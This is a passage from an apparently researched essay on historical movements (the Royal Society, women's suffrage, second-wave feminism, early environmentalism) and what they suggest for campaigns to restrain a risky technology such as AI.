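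Still, the rules had an obvious appeal in a country that had just fought a civil war, because people who disagreed about religion or politics could agree on what they observed, such as a candle going out. *The Culture of Capitalism*, a review of Mokyr's work, stresses that Bacon and Newton wanted peaceful ways to settle disagreements in a violent age.

### Why it took hold

In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that Puritan values had helped science. Puritans were strict Protestants who praised hard work, useful results and the study of God's creation. Merton thought these values made science a respectable way to spend a life, not that Puritans set out to promote it. Of 68 early members of the Royal Society whose religious views he could find, he classed 42 as Puritans, a much larger share than in the population. The count depends on a broad definition of Puritan. Galileo, Descartes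 and Evangelista Torricelli, who invented the barometer, were all Catholics, so Merton's argument can at most help explain why science did well in England.

Mokyr gives more credit to individuals and to competition. He calls Bacon and Newton "cultural entrepreneurs", people who change what others believe (Mokyr 2013). According to Raj Persaud's *An interview with Joel Mokyr, author of A Culture of Growth*, Bacon's programme won partly because it appealed to many different people and partly because such entrepreneurs marketed it well. Bacon's own counterfactual impact is hard to judge. Galileo published his first discoveries with the telescope in 1610, ten years before *Novum Organum*, so the new astronomy did not depend on Bacon. He more plausibly influenced how English scientists organised and how much they cared about being useful. Even so, a scientific society might well have appeared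 in England without him. The French crown founded its own academy of sciences in 1666, though not independently, since the French knew about the London society.

Most scholars needed a rich patron, and patrons competed for them. In 1666 the mathematician Vincenzo Viviani had offers from the kings of France and Poland, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany made a counter-offer to keep him. Europe's divisions also made it hard to silence people. Galileo published his last great book in Leiden, out of reach of the Inquisition. The friar Tommaso Campanella wrote seven books during 27 years in a Neapolitan prison, then went to Paris and received a royal pension. In Mokyr's account, the authorities failed to suppress new ideas more because they were too busy fighting each other to act together than because they had become tolerant.

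Mokyr accepts that Europe's political division was far from enough to cause the Scientific Revolution by itself, and that it led to terrible wars. The continent had been divided for centuries before 1500 without a comparable change in science. He thinks the Scientific Revolution also needed the Republic of Letters, which let a scholar in a small state win a reputation across the continent.

Frickel and Gross wanted a theory that would cover other intellectual movements too. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) sets out their four propositions, and the English case fits them fairly well.

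A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high intellectual status are unhappy with the main ideas of the day. Bacon had held one of the highest offices in the country, and Boyle was the son of an earl.

A movement is more likely to succeed when it can get money, jobs, equipment and prestige. The English experimenters had university posts, private fortunes and royal approval, but very few paid research jobs, and their progress was uneven.

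A movement also needs places where its members can regularly meet possible recruits. The experimenters met at Oxford in the 1650s and then every week at Gresham College.

Finally, members have to connect their ideas to the concerns of the people they want to convince. Boyle told Christians that experiments revealed God's work. The movement's members told the king's officials that experiments could help with navigation, and they offered gentlemen who were tired of religious quarrels a calm evening watching air pump experiments.

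Alchemy arguably met all four conditions too, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. Alchemy had princely patrons, places to work, a promise of wealth, and admirers as eminent as Boyle and Newton, yet by the later eighteenth century few chemists believed that anyone could make gold. Frickel told Muehlhauser that people are largely mistaken to think the best new ideas drive science, and that ideas win because their supporters build networks and alliances. That seems too strong, because chemists dropped the well-established theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, when Antoine Lavoisier's experiments showed that it did not exist. Organisation may determine which ideas get a hearing, but not which of them survive testing. Frickel and Gross offered their propositions as a starting point, and Frickel has since called for comparisons across countries and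 disciplines, because case studies alone cannot support general claims.

### Keeping out of politics and religion

The Royal Society said it kept out of politics and religion. Thomas Sprat wrote in its first history, published in 1667, that it admitted men of different religions, countries and professions. This policy let former enemies work together. John Wilkins, who chaired the founding meeting, was Oliver Cromwell's brother-in-law, and the first president, Viscount Brouncker, was a royalist. Neutrality also helped the Society get its royal charter, since Charles II would not have granted one to a club he suspected of plotting.

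The king's favour helped the Society less than it might seem. Samuel Pepys recorded in his diary that Charles laughed at the Society for spending its time weighing air. In 1667, during a war with the Dutch, the government locked Oldenburg in the Tower of London for about two months, and his foreign letters probably counted against him. Even so, taking sides openly in politics could have harmed the Society much more. After Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808, some Spanish admirers of the Enlightenment took posts under the French, and many of their countrymen came to associate reform with the invaders.

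Neutrality also had drawbacks for people the Society left out. Hobbes, the best-known philosopher in England, never became a member, and no woman did until 1945. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Scientific Revolution, the Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes Sprat's hope for a time when craftsmen would have "Philosophical heads" and philosophers would have "Mechanical Hands". But few working craftsmen joined, and the reports mostly didn't name the assistants who did the hard work of running the pumps. Because the Society avoided politics, it also had little to say about who would benefit from its discoveries or who might suffer from them. Yet its members favored useful work, and they were happy to study gunnery and navigation for a state that was fighting for trade and colonies.

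### How new ideas displace old ones

Several researchers have tested whether older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories, and found little support for the idea. The physicist Max Planck had written that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a younger generation grows up with it. If Planck was right, campaigners who want to change a profession should focus on its students rather than its leaders.

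Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), tested a related idea in modern biomedical research, where most work refines existing theories. They started with 12,935 elite American life scientists and picked out the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They took the papers each of these scientists had led in the last five years of life and used an algorithm to find other papers on very similar topics, which gave 3,076 narrow subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields in which similar elite scientists were still alive.

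After a leading scientist died, papers by that person's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by around 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The new papers came mostly from scientists new to the subfield, and were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions using more recent ideas from elsewhere, and mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's work.

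Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such eminent scientists, rather than being kept out through control of money and journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 scientists had sat on the panels that review government grants, and only three had edited journals. Newcomers also seemed to hold back where the dead scientist's collaborators still controlled grants or worked closely together, but those differences were often too small to be sure of.

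Planck was partly right, since leading scientists do seem to discourage new approaches, even when they don't mean to. But the newcomers rarely overturned what the subfield believed, and they did not publish more in total, since they wrote less on other subjects. These results come from the life sciences and may not apply to seventeenth-century natural philosophy, which had no grant panels and very few paid researchers. The results suggest that a small movement may find it easier to bring a new idea into a field that no single figure dominates, or to help start a new field, as funders did many times in the twentieth century.

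### How long it took

Bacon published *Novum Organum* in 1620 and died decades before the meeting at Gresham College in 1660. The Royal Society received its charter in 1662, and the *Philosophical Transactions* began in 1665. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, 67 years after Bacon's book. Wilson argues that the change Bacon had hoped for really came in the eighteenth century, when new institutions and publications created an international scientific community.

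Industry took longer still. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, accepts that seventeenth-century science had little direct effect on the main inventions of the Industrial Revolution, which began around 1760, and that average incomes did not rise much until later. The machines therefore came about 140 years after Bacon wrote, and general prosperity came closer to 200 years after. The eventual gains were very large. An economy growing by 0.2% a year takes about 350 years to double, while one growing by 1.5% takes about 47.

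Craftsmen could achieve a lot without new science. Between 1685 and 1810 the real price of watches fell by an average of 1.3% a year, to about a fifth of its original level, with no major invention after the first few years. Mokyr argues that improvements of this kind would eventually have run out. The steam engine shows how science helped to keep them going. Thomas Newcomen, a Dartmouth blacksmith with little education, built the first working atmospheric engine in 1712, and it relied on air pressure, which Torricelli and Boyle had studied. James Watt, who later improved the engine, took advice from two of Scotland's best scientists. Mokyr also points to the huge effort people in the eighteenth century put into counting, measuring and cataloguing things they could not yet explain, as Bacon had recommended.

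This case gives small groups some reason for hope, because a few dozen people created institutions that are still running more than 350 years later. They needed institutions that would outlast their founders. Great observatories in the medieval Islamic world tended to close when their patrons died, according to the London Review of Books. But people worried about a technology that is changing every few months cannot wait decades for institutions to form, as happened with Bacon's ideas.

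### Standards of evidence without restraint

The most transferable part of this history is how the experimenters built trust. They reported failures, separated what they had seen from what they thought it meant, and credited people who published early. A new field studying technological risk could adopt all of these habits, which would probably make it more credible to outsiders. However, they work best for events that people can repeat, as Boyle could by running the pump again for a sceptic. Since nobody can demonstrate a global catastrophe, researchers can only test smaller things that might lead to one. They then have to argue about how much those tests show, which is the kind of argument about causes that Boyle tried to leave out.

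The Scientific Revolution is much less useful as a model for restraining a technology. Its members wanted people to have more power over nature, and they had no programme for deciding when people had too much. Some of that power did great harm. Mokyr argues that better technology enabled Europeans to conquer other peoples and to ship enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. The slave trade, which Clarkson and Wilberforce fought, depended on navigation skills that the Royal Society was eager to improve.

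In Bacon's *New Atlantis*, the scientists of Salomon's House meet to decide which inventions to publish, and swear an oath to keep the others secret, sometimes even from the state. The Royal Society set up nothing like this, and the Republic of Letters rewarded people for publishing their discoveries. A secret committee would also have struggled in a Europe full of competing states. The Inquisition could not stop Galileo's last book, because a printer in Leiden was willing to publish it. People who want to hold back a dangerous technology face a similar problem, since a developer who meets limits in one country may be welcomed in another.

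## Feminism

Feminism is a group of movements that seek equal rights and standing for women. Its first long campaign, for suffrage (the right to vote), took 72 years in the United States and 62 in Britain. A second period of activism began in the 1960s and dealt with employment, violence, medicine and the law. The suffrage campaign offers better evidence than the campaign against the slave trade because researchers can compare dozens of states and countries that faced the same demand and gave in at different times.

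### The United States, 1848 to 1920

In 1840 an antislavery conference in London made its women delegates sit in the gallery. Two women there, Elizabeth Cady Stanton and the Quaker Lucretia Mott, decided to hold a convention on women's rights. It met in 1848 at Seneca Falls, a small town in New York, and drew about 300 people, according to Mead's *The Woman Suffrage Movement in the United States* (2018). The attendees approved every resolution unanimously except the demand for the vote, which passed narrowly.

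The movement split after the Civil War over the Fifteenth Amendment, which gave the vote to Black men but not to women. Stanton and her ally Susan B. Anthony opposed it and took money for their newspaper from George Francis Train, a financier and outspoken racist. Lucy Stone and most prominent Black activists supported the amendment because they thought Black men needed the vote more urgently than women did. The two sides ran rival national associations from 1869 until 1890.

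The first victory owed little to either association. Wyoming Territory had no organised suffrage movement when it gave women the vote in 1869. Mead thinks the Democratic legislature probably hoped to embarrass a Republican governor. According to the National Park Service's *Woman Suffrage in the West*, the bill's sponsor opposed votes for Black men, and believed that if they could vote, white women should too. Campaigners seem to have played a larger part in the victories in Colorado in 1893 and Idaho in 1896, where they had allies in the Populists, a farmers' movement.

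Most suffrage campaigns failed. In 1916 Carrie Chapman Catt, the president of the main suffrage association, counted 480 campaigns in state legislatures and 41 referendums, which had produced nine victories, all in the West. Ulrich (2020) points out in *Woman Suffrage West to East* that no state east of the Mississippi gave women full voting rights in 1915. New York's legislature had rejected every appeal from 1876 to 1913.

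After 1910 younger suffragists changed the movement's methods. Abigail Scott Duniway, who had led the Oregon campaign for decades, preferred quiet lobbying because public campaigns alerted the liquor industry, which feared that women would vote to ban alcohol. Oregon's voters rejected suffrage repeatedly until younger women took over the state organisation and won in 1912. California's voters had also rejected suffrage, in 1896. In 1911 suffragists there gave speeches from cars and outside factories, printed leaflets in several languages, and worked with a separate group of wage-earning women. They won by 3,587 votes and attributed the victory to a large rise in support among urban workers.

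These cases come close to a test of strategy, since the same states voted differently after the methods changed. But the Progressive movement, which wanted many other democratic reforms, was growing in the West at the same time. And large public campaigns failed in New York, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and New Jersey in 1915. New York's suffragists raised $100,000 within days of losing, campaigned again, and won two years later by more than 100,000 votes.

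The final push for suffrage combined lobbying with outside pressure, though the leaders of the two efforts disliked each other. Catt lobbied President Woodrow Wilson and encouraged suffragists to help with the war. Alice Paul, who had learned from British militants but rejected their violence, led the National Woman's Party. From January 1917 its members stood silently outside the White House with banners. Police arrested 218 women, and some went on hunger strike in prison, where officials force-fed them. Catt was furious when Paul's group campaigned against Democrats in the West, because she needed Democratic votes.

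The House of Representatives passed the suffrage amendment in January 1918 with exactly the two-thirds majority it needed. The Senate rejected it by two votes that September. Suffragists campaigned against unsympathetic politicians in the 1918 elections, and more than a hundred new supporters won seats. The old Senate rejected the amendment again in February 1919, by a single vote, but the new Congress passed it in June. Tennessee became the last state needed to ratify it in August 1920, when a young legislator named Harry Burn unexpectedly voted yes after getting a letter from his mother. Connecticut ratified the next month, so a no vote from Burn might only have caused a delay, although people often tell this story as proof that one person can change history.

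### Whom the suffragists left out

In the 1890s the national association tried to win over the white South. Some southern suffragists argued that white women's votes would help preserve white supremacy. Anthony asked Frederick Douglass, the Black abolitionist who had supported women's suffrage since Seneca Falls, to stay away from the association's 1895 convention in Atlanta. At its 1903 convention in New Orleans, the association excluded Black suffragists and approved of literacy tests for voters.

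The plan failed even by its own standards, because southern states found other ways to stop Black men voting and still refused to enfranchise white women. The association later dropped the most open racism but kept tolerating segregation in its own ranks, partly because it hoped to overcome southern opposition to a federal amendment. That later choice is harder to judge as a tactic, since the amendment needed a few southern states and Tennessee provided the last ratification it required. Black women bore the consequences, as southern officials kept them from voting for decades after 1920.

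Black women also organised separately. Ida B. Wells-Barnett and Mary Church Terrell worked through the National Association of Colored Women, which campaigned against segregation and racial violence as well as for the vote. Humanities New York's *Winning the Vote* notes that Black women often found the main suffrage organisations too narrow. A coalition that drops some of its members to please a powerful opponent may therefore lose people who would have worked for it, without gaining anything in return.

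### Britain and the dispute over militancy

In 1866 about 1,500 British women signed a petition for the vote, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then an MP, presented it to Parliament. The next year Mill proposed changing "man" to "person" in a bill to widen the franchise, and lost by 196 votes to 73. Thirty years of lobbying persuaded enough MPs that in 1897 a suffrage bill won its first main vote in the Commons by a majority of 71. But no government would give such a bill the time it needed to become law.

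Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union in 1903 to break this deadlock. Its members, whom a newspaper called suffragettes, heckled ministers. Later they broke windows, went on hunger strike and set fire to empty buildings. Millicent Fawcett led a much larger group of law-abiding suffragists.

There are two main arguments that militancy helped. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) argues that people who challenge a society's idea of proper behaviour may have to behave improperly. A woman who broke windows and refused to pay taxes drew attention to her lack of any proper way to take part in politics. *Women & the Vote* (Teele, 2020) suggests a positive radical flank effect, in which the militants made Fawcett's group look respectable and so got it a hearing from politicians and newspapers.

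The historian Martin Pugh argued in *The March of the Women* (2000) that peaceful suffragists had largely won over the Commons before militancy began, and that the violence later gave wavering politicians an excuse to oppose suffrage. The best evidence is two votes on similar bills. MPs supported suffrage by 255 to 88 in May 1911, and rejected it by 222 to 208 in March 1912, a few weeks after suffragettes smashed shop windows across London's West End. However, Irish Nationalist MPs had also changed sides, because they feared a fight over suffrage would endanger self-government for Ireland. Fawcett's group kept growing in these years, and some of its new members may have first heard of the cause through the militants.

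When war began in 1914, Pankhurst ended the militant campaign. The 1918 Act gave the vote to men at 21, but to women only from 30, and generally only if they or their husbands met a property qualification. Women got the vote on equal terms in 1928. The 1918 Act left out most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories, and France fought the same war but did not enfranchise women until 1944. Both facts are evidence against the view, held by many people, that the vote was a reward for war work. Teele sees the restrictions as a bargain in which conservative politicians accepted women voters on terms that would not greatly disadvantage their own party.

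Militancy plausibly helped in its early years, when it mainly brought publicity, and did harm once the arson began. But by the time Parliament acted, the suffragettes had been quiet for more than three years, though some politicians may have feared that they would start again. This case can't settle whether militancy would help a modern campaign, and people who cite the suffragettes as proof that property damage works are claiming more than historians know.

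### Why legislators agreed

In *How Movements Win* (2001), Holly McCammon and colleagues compared American states to test several explanations for why women won the vote in some states before others. Women had won substantial voting rights in 29 states before the Nineteenth Amendment. The study covered 1866 to 1919 and used event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates what makes an event more likely in a given year in places where it has not yet happened. The researchers considered the suffragists' resources and arguments, and ordinary political opportunities, such as how hard a state made it to change its voting laws. They also measured what they called gendered opportunities, changes in women's lives that made male lawmakers more willing to accept women as voters.

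States were more likely to grant women the vote when more women had entered higher education, the professions and civic organisations, even after the researchers controlled for the other factors. These gendered opportunities may not have caused the victories, because a state with many women doctors probably differed from its neighbours in other ways that the data did not capture. One generation of activists may also have created some of these opportunities for the next. *Breaking and Entering*, a later study, examines whether women's clubs and the suffrage movement helped women to become lawyers.

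In an earlier study, *Stirring Up Suffrage Sentiment*, McCammon (2000) found that suffragists did not need favourable politics to organise. The formation of state suffrage groups depended on suffragists' resources and on how they presented their arguments. So the conditions that let a movement start may differ from those that let it win.

Political scientists pay more attention to what politicians stood to gain. McConnaughy, in *The Woman Suffrage Movement in America*, asks why legislators would add voters who might remove them from office. Teele, in *Forging the Franchise*, argues that they did so when elections were close and a party expected to win many of the new votes. A broad movement helped by showing politicians that women would vote and by offering a network that could bring them to the polls. Ideology mattered less than one might expect. In 32 countries Teele examined, the leaders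 in office when women got the vote were almost evenly split between left, centre and right.

This explanation fits cases where a parliament refused one year and agreed the next. It also limits how far suffrage can serve as a model. Suffragists could offer politicians millions of new voters, but people who want to prevent a catastrophe are asking for protection for existing voters and for future people, who can't vote.

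Switzerland was a rich democracy, yet its male voters rejected women's suffrage in a national referendum in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971. The last canton gave women the vote in 1990, according to the library summary of *Why Movements Succeed or Fail*, a comparison of the Swiss and American movements. Teele blames the delay partly on the caution of Swiss suffragists, who made less use of rallies and marches. But they also had to persuade a majority of men in a referendum, which British suffragists never had to do.

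### How a demand becomes normal

Finnemore and Sikkink used women's suffrage to explain how new norms spread between countries. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a certain kind of actor, in this case a state. The two divide a norm's development into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. They need an organisation to work through and a way of describing the problem that makes an accepted practice look wrong. For women's suffrage, this stage lasted more than eighty years. By 1930 about twenty states, roughly a third of the total, had given women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffragists at home.

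In the second stage, the cascade, enough countries have adopted the norm that others follow quickly, because their leaders want to belong, look legitimate and be well thought of. About 48 more countries gave women the vote in the twenty years after 1930, some without domestic pressure. In the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Politicians today don't debate whether women should vote, and Teele notes that since 1950 every new constitution that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms.

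The statistical support comes from Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997). *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* covered 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that the influence of national politics and organisations declined over the century while that of international links grew. But imitation wasn't the only way that women's suffrage spread. Teele estimates that conquerors or colonial rulers imposed it in 28% of the countries that adopted it, and that another 15% enfranchised men and women together when they first held elections.

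The tipping point is also easier to identify afterwards than to predict. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before a third of states have adopted it, but they acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why or when norms tip. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The campaign against alcohol, for example, was powerful and many of the same women ran it, but it never reached one worldwide.

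They add that some states are critical, meaning that their refusal would defeat the purpose of the norm. Their example is the treaty against land mines, which had about 60 supporters in May 1997 and more than 120 by that December. France and Britain made land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country that had none. Suffrage had no critical states in this sense, because a woman in New Zealand could vote whatever France did. A dangerous technology is more like land mines, and in some cases worse, since one country that refuses to stop could put everyone at risk.

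### Equality through the courts

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned sex discrimination in employment. The agency in charge barely enforced the ban, and in 1966 a group that included the writer Betty Friedan and the lawyer Pauli Murray founded the National Organization for Women to pressure the agency. In Britain, women who sewed car seats at Ford's Dagenham factory went on strike in 1968, and Parliament passed an Equal Pay Act two years later.

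American feminists also went to court. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of a dead person's estate. It was the first time the Court had used the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection to strike down a law for discriminating against women. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who helped write the brief in that case, then led a series of cases for the American Civil Liberties Union. She picked them carefully and took small steps. She represented some men, such as a widower denied the benefits a widow would have received, because their cases helped male judges see that the laws rested on stereotypes. By 1976 the Court required governments to give strong reasons for treating men and women differently.

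The Equal Rights Amendment, or ERA, would have written equality of the sexes into the Constitution. Alice Paul's party had it introduced in Congress in 1923. Congress passed it in 1972, and thirty of the 38 states needed ratified it within about a year. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist in Illinois, organised housewives against it. They brought legislators home-made bread and warned them that the ERA would send women into combat. Only 35 states had ratified when the extended deadline passed in June 1982, and five of those had voted to withdraw.

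The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who had worked for the Equal Rights Amendment in Illinois, explained its defeat in *Why We Lost the ERA* (1986). Polls showed that most Americans supported the amendment, but many of those supporters liked equal rights as a principle and did not want women's roles to change much. Phyllis Schlafly's side won by turning the debate from the principle to its possible effects.

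Mansbridge thought the ERA would have changed little in the short run, because the courts had already struck down many of the laws it was meant to remove. Supporters needed large promises to keep volunteers working for ten years, but those promises frightened legislators. Many feminist lawyers insisted that the amendment would require the army to send women into combat on the same terms as men. Mansbridge thought judges would probably have left that decision to the military, so the movement was defending an unpopular result that might never have happened. She partly blamed volunteering itself. People who work unpaid for a cause need to believe in it strongly, and they spend much of their time with others who agree, so they can easily lose touch with the people they have to persuade.

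The legal scholar Reva Siegel has since argued that the campaign achieved much of its aim anyway, because the long public argument influenced how judges understood equality. This is hard to prove, but if she is right, a campaign can fail to win its formal demand and still have some counterfactual impact. Mansbridge's explanation suggests that polls can mislead campaigners, because broad support for a principle, such as making a technology safe, may shrink once opponents point out what people would have to give up for it.

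### Hidden leaders

Many younger feminists of the late 1960s distrusted formal organisations like Friedan's. They met in small groups without officers or rules, where women talked about their own lives and found that they shared problems they had thought were private. Jo Freeman, an activist who later became a political scientist, criticised this way of organising in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970.

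Freeman argued that there is no such thing as a group without structure. If a group doesn't choose its leaders openly, a circle of friends will usually end up leading it. They talk between meetings, listen to each other more, and settle things before other members hear about them. They may do this without plotting or even knowing that they are in charge. But other members can't remove them, because they hold no official position. Journalists also want someone to quote, so they pick a spokesperson whom the group never chose, and the other members resent her for it.

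Freeman thought such groups worked well for conversation but badly for getting anything done. She proposed that groups assign specific tasks to specific people democratically, hold them accountable to the group, rotate the jobs, and share information and resources widely. The anarchist Cathy Levine replied that large formal organisations oppress people too, and that small groups of friends are a strength. Freeman wrote from experience and did not compare groups systematically, so her essay can't show how often informal groups fail. Her description of how informal groups can conceal who holds power is still convincing, and fits many young movements that recruit through friends.

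### Violence against women in seventy countries

*The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change* (2012), by Mala Htun and Laurel Weldon, is one of the broadest tests of whether feminist organising changes policy. It covers 70 countries, home to most of the world's population, in 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005. Htun and Weldon scored each government from 0 to 10 on how much it was doing about violence against women. A government earned points for funding shelters and crisis centres, for laws against domestic violence and sexual assault, and for measures such as training police and running public campaigns.

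The main factor they tested was the strength of autonomous feminist movements. They counted a movement as autonomous if its organisations put women's status first and were not branches of a political party, trade union, the state or some other body. They judged each movement's strength from histories, lists of organisations and other accounts of its activity and support.

Strong autonomous movements predicted broader policy more consistently than national wealth, left-wing parties or the number of women in parliament. Htun and Weldon attribute this to differing priorities. Parties and unions have other goals and tend to put off an issue that divides their members or seems to concern only women, while an independent group can keep raising it. Women in parliament may want to help, but they also answer to their parties.

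Htun and Weldon also found that international agreements had more effect where strong local movements could use them, for instance by holding a government to a treaty it had signed. This complicates the idea of a norm cascade. If international pressure took over from domestic movements once a norm was established, domestic feminists should have mattered less by 2005. Suffrage may have spread more easily because a government can grant the vote with one law, while shelters and police training need money every year.

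The study measured what governments adopted, so a country could score well without enforcing its laws or reducing violence. The researchers judged the strength of movements partly from written accounts, and people may write more about movements that win. Governments that are open to women's demands may also make it easier for feminists to organise, which would explain some of the correlation. Even with these limits, the study is stronger evidence than a collection of famous victories, because it includes countries where feminists were weak and countries where little changed.

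### The pill and its warnings

Women also organised against nuclear weapons, through Women Strike for Peace and at Greenham Common, and feminist groups joined a walkout over AI in 2026. But feminists' longest arguments about technology have been with doctors and drug companies.

The feminist Margaret Sanger, who founded the American birth control movement, encouraged the research that led to the contraceptive pill, and Katharine McCormick, a former suffrage leader, paid for most of it. US regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960, and within a decade millions of women were taking it. By 1968 British researchers had shown that it raised the risk of dangerous blood clots. Many American doctors did not tell their patients, because they thought the risk was small and a warning would only cause alarm.

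The journalist Barbara Seaman collected the evidence in *The Doctors' Case Against the Pill* (1969), which helped persuade Senator Gaylord Nelson to hold hearings in January 1970. No woman who had used the pill was on the witness list. Alice Wolfson and other members of a Washington women's group stood up in the hearing room and shouted questions about why, and television cameras filmed them. A poll the next month found that 18% of American women on the pill had recently stopped taking it.

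In March the Food and Drug Administration announced that every packet would carry a leaflet for the patient. The first draft had about 600 words, but after doctors and manufacturers objected, the agency adopted a version of about 100 words that mentioned blood clots and told women to ask their doctor for more information. It was still one of the first warnings that American patients received with a prescription drug. A much fuller leaflet followed in 1978. By then Seaman, Wolfson and others had founded the National Women's Health Network, which continued to watch the regulators.

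The campaign worked quickly, but it had advantages that campaigners against less familiar risks would lack. The harm had already happened, scientists had measured it, and the users could speak for themselves. The activists also had a sympathetic senator and asked for information, which cost the companies much less than a ban would have. The hearings may also have done harm, since women who suddenly stopped taking the pill could become pregnant. A later British scare gives better evidence of that danger. Regulators warned in 1995 that some newer pills carried a higher risk of clots, and abortions in England and Wales rose by about 9% the next year.

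### Opposing reproductive technology

Another group of feminists tried to stop a technology altogether. The Feminist International Network of Resistance to Reproductive and Genetic Engineering (FINRRAGE) began in 1984 and adopted this name at a conference in Sweden in 1985. Its founders included the American journalist Gena Corea and the academics Jalna Hanmer, Renate Klein and Robyn Rowland. It had members in dozens of countries, held an important meeting in Bangladesh in 1989, and ran an academic journal.

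FINRRAGE opposed in vitro fertilisation (IVF), commercial surrogacy, genetic screening of embryos and some long-acting contraceptives. Its members argued that doctors were experimenting on women with strong hormones, that clinics exaggerated their success, and that the technology strengthened the idea that a woman must have children. They also thought that selecting embryos would lead to new forms of eugenics. Some of their criticism was well founded. When Corea and a colleague surveyed American IVF clinics in 1985, about half of those that replied had never produced a live birth.

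But FINRRAGE did not come close to stopping IVF, which improved and spread. More than ten million children have been born through it. FINRRAGE did contribute to public debate in Australia and West Germany, both of which had strict laws on embryo research by 1990, though churches, doctors and, in Germany, the memory of Nazi medicine also influenced those laws.

Other feminists disagreed with FINRRAGE from the start. The sociologist Michelle Stanworth and others objected that it treated infertile women as victims of pressure who could not really choose. This was a serious problem for a movement that defended a woman's right to decide about abortion. IVF patients also wanted the treatment badly and could see its benefits in their own children, while many of the harms FINRRAGE predicted were social and gradual. The pill campaign had spoken for a technology's users, but FINRRAGE often had to argue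 against what users said they wanted. People who want to restrain a popular AI product may find themselves in the same position.

### Feminist criticism of effective altruism

In 2023 the feminist writer Carol J. Adams and the philosophers Alice Crary and Lori Gruen published *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of critical essays on EA. Many contributors work on behalf of animals. They mainly object that funders who want measurable results favour projects with countable outcomes, such as hens moved out of cages, and neglect slower work to change institutions and ways of thinking. Brenda Sanders, who runs vegan projects in Black neighbourhoods of Baltimore, writes that this approach fails community activists, whose results are hard to count.

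Crary argues that effective altruists have a deeper problem than a poor choice of measures, because they try to judge the world from a detached standpoint, as if nobody's history or relationships mattered, and so miss things that people involved in a struggle can see. She also thinks they tend to take existing institutions for granted and ask how to do some good within them. Several contributors draw on feminist ethics of care, which treats attention to particular people as a source of moral knowledge.

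The philosopher Brian Berkey had answered an earlier version of this objection in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018). He argued that effective altruists are committed to doing the most good they can, so if changing an institution would do more good than distributing bed nets, they should change the institution. Defenders can add that campaigns against cages do change the rules of an industry. Crary replies that being willing in principle to support structural change does little good if effective altruists can't recognise the value of such change with their usual methods of assessment.

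The suffrage movement gives the critics some support. By 1909, American suffragists had won the vote in only four states in six decades, and a funder judging them by those results might well have given the money to someone else. But hopeless campaigns have poor records too, so a funder still needs a way to recognize the ones that could succeed. McCammon's findings suggest looking for earlier changes that make victory more likely, such as women entering colleges and professions.

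The complaint about measurement applies less to effective altruists who work on catastrophic risk, since they already have to rely mostly on judgement. But that makes it matter more whose judgement counts. Freeman's questions about informal power also apply when a few funders and their advisers decide which work is promising, often after talking to people they know and trust.

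## Environmentalism from 1962 to 1990

American environmentalists got a new federal agency and more than a dozen major laws in about eleven years, whereas American suffragists campaigned for 72 years to win the vote. Those eleven years began in 1969, when environmentalists were barely a movement. The historian Adam Rome says in Harvard Gazette's *How Earth Day moved environmentalism front and center* (2020) that nobody used the phrase "environmental movement" until around 1970. The speed of these changes appeals to people who worry about a fast-moving technology, so it matters whether the movement produced the laws or both had other causes.

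### Silent Spring and visible pollution

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and popular writer, published *Silent Spring* in 1962. She explained how DDT and similar insecticides build up in animals' bodies as one species eats another, and how they kill birds and fish. Older conservation groups had mostly tried to protect land and wildlife, but Carson wrote about poisons that were also in people's gardens and food. Chemical companies attacked her, but President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in 1963. The US government banned most uses of DDT in 1972.

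Other pollution was obvious. Petrol contained lead, and skies over Birmingham, Alabama, were often brown (University at Buffalo, 2020). In January 1969 an oil platform blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and that June the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. Legal Planet's *Commemorating the National Environmental Policy Act's 50th* (2020) credits these events with helping to spur the movement. But the Cuyahoga had burned many times before, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage. *Time* magazine illustrated its report on the 1969 fire with a photograph of the 1952 one. The river became a national scandal in 1969 because Americans had by then started to care about pollution.

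### How much concern grew

Muehlhauser reports that the share of Americans who wanted the government to give more attention to air and water pollution rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* explains that these figures come from two Gallup polls, which asked people to pick the three problems that should get the most attention from a list of ten national problems. Pollution came ninth in 1965, just behind highway safety, and second in 1970, just behind crime. The second poll took place in late April, right after Earth Day, so 53% may have been a peak.

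Other polls suggest a steadier rise. The share of Americans who called air pollution a serious problem rose from 28% in 1965 to 69% by the end of the decade, according to the Mackinac Center's *Earth Day Thirty Years Later*. Hazel Erskine's 1972 compilation of polls shows that the share was already 55% in November 1968, two months before the oil spill. The disasters of 1969 therefore can't have started the rise, though they may have sped it up. Concern also outlasted the publicity. Fewer people named pollution as the country's biggest problem after 1970, but in Harris surveys the share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976.

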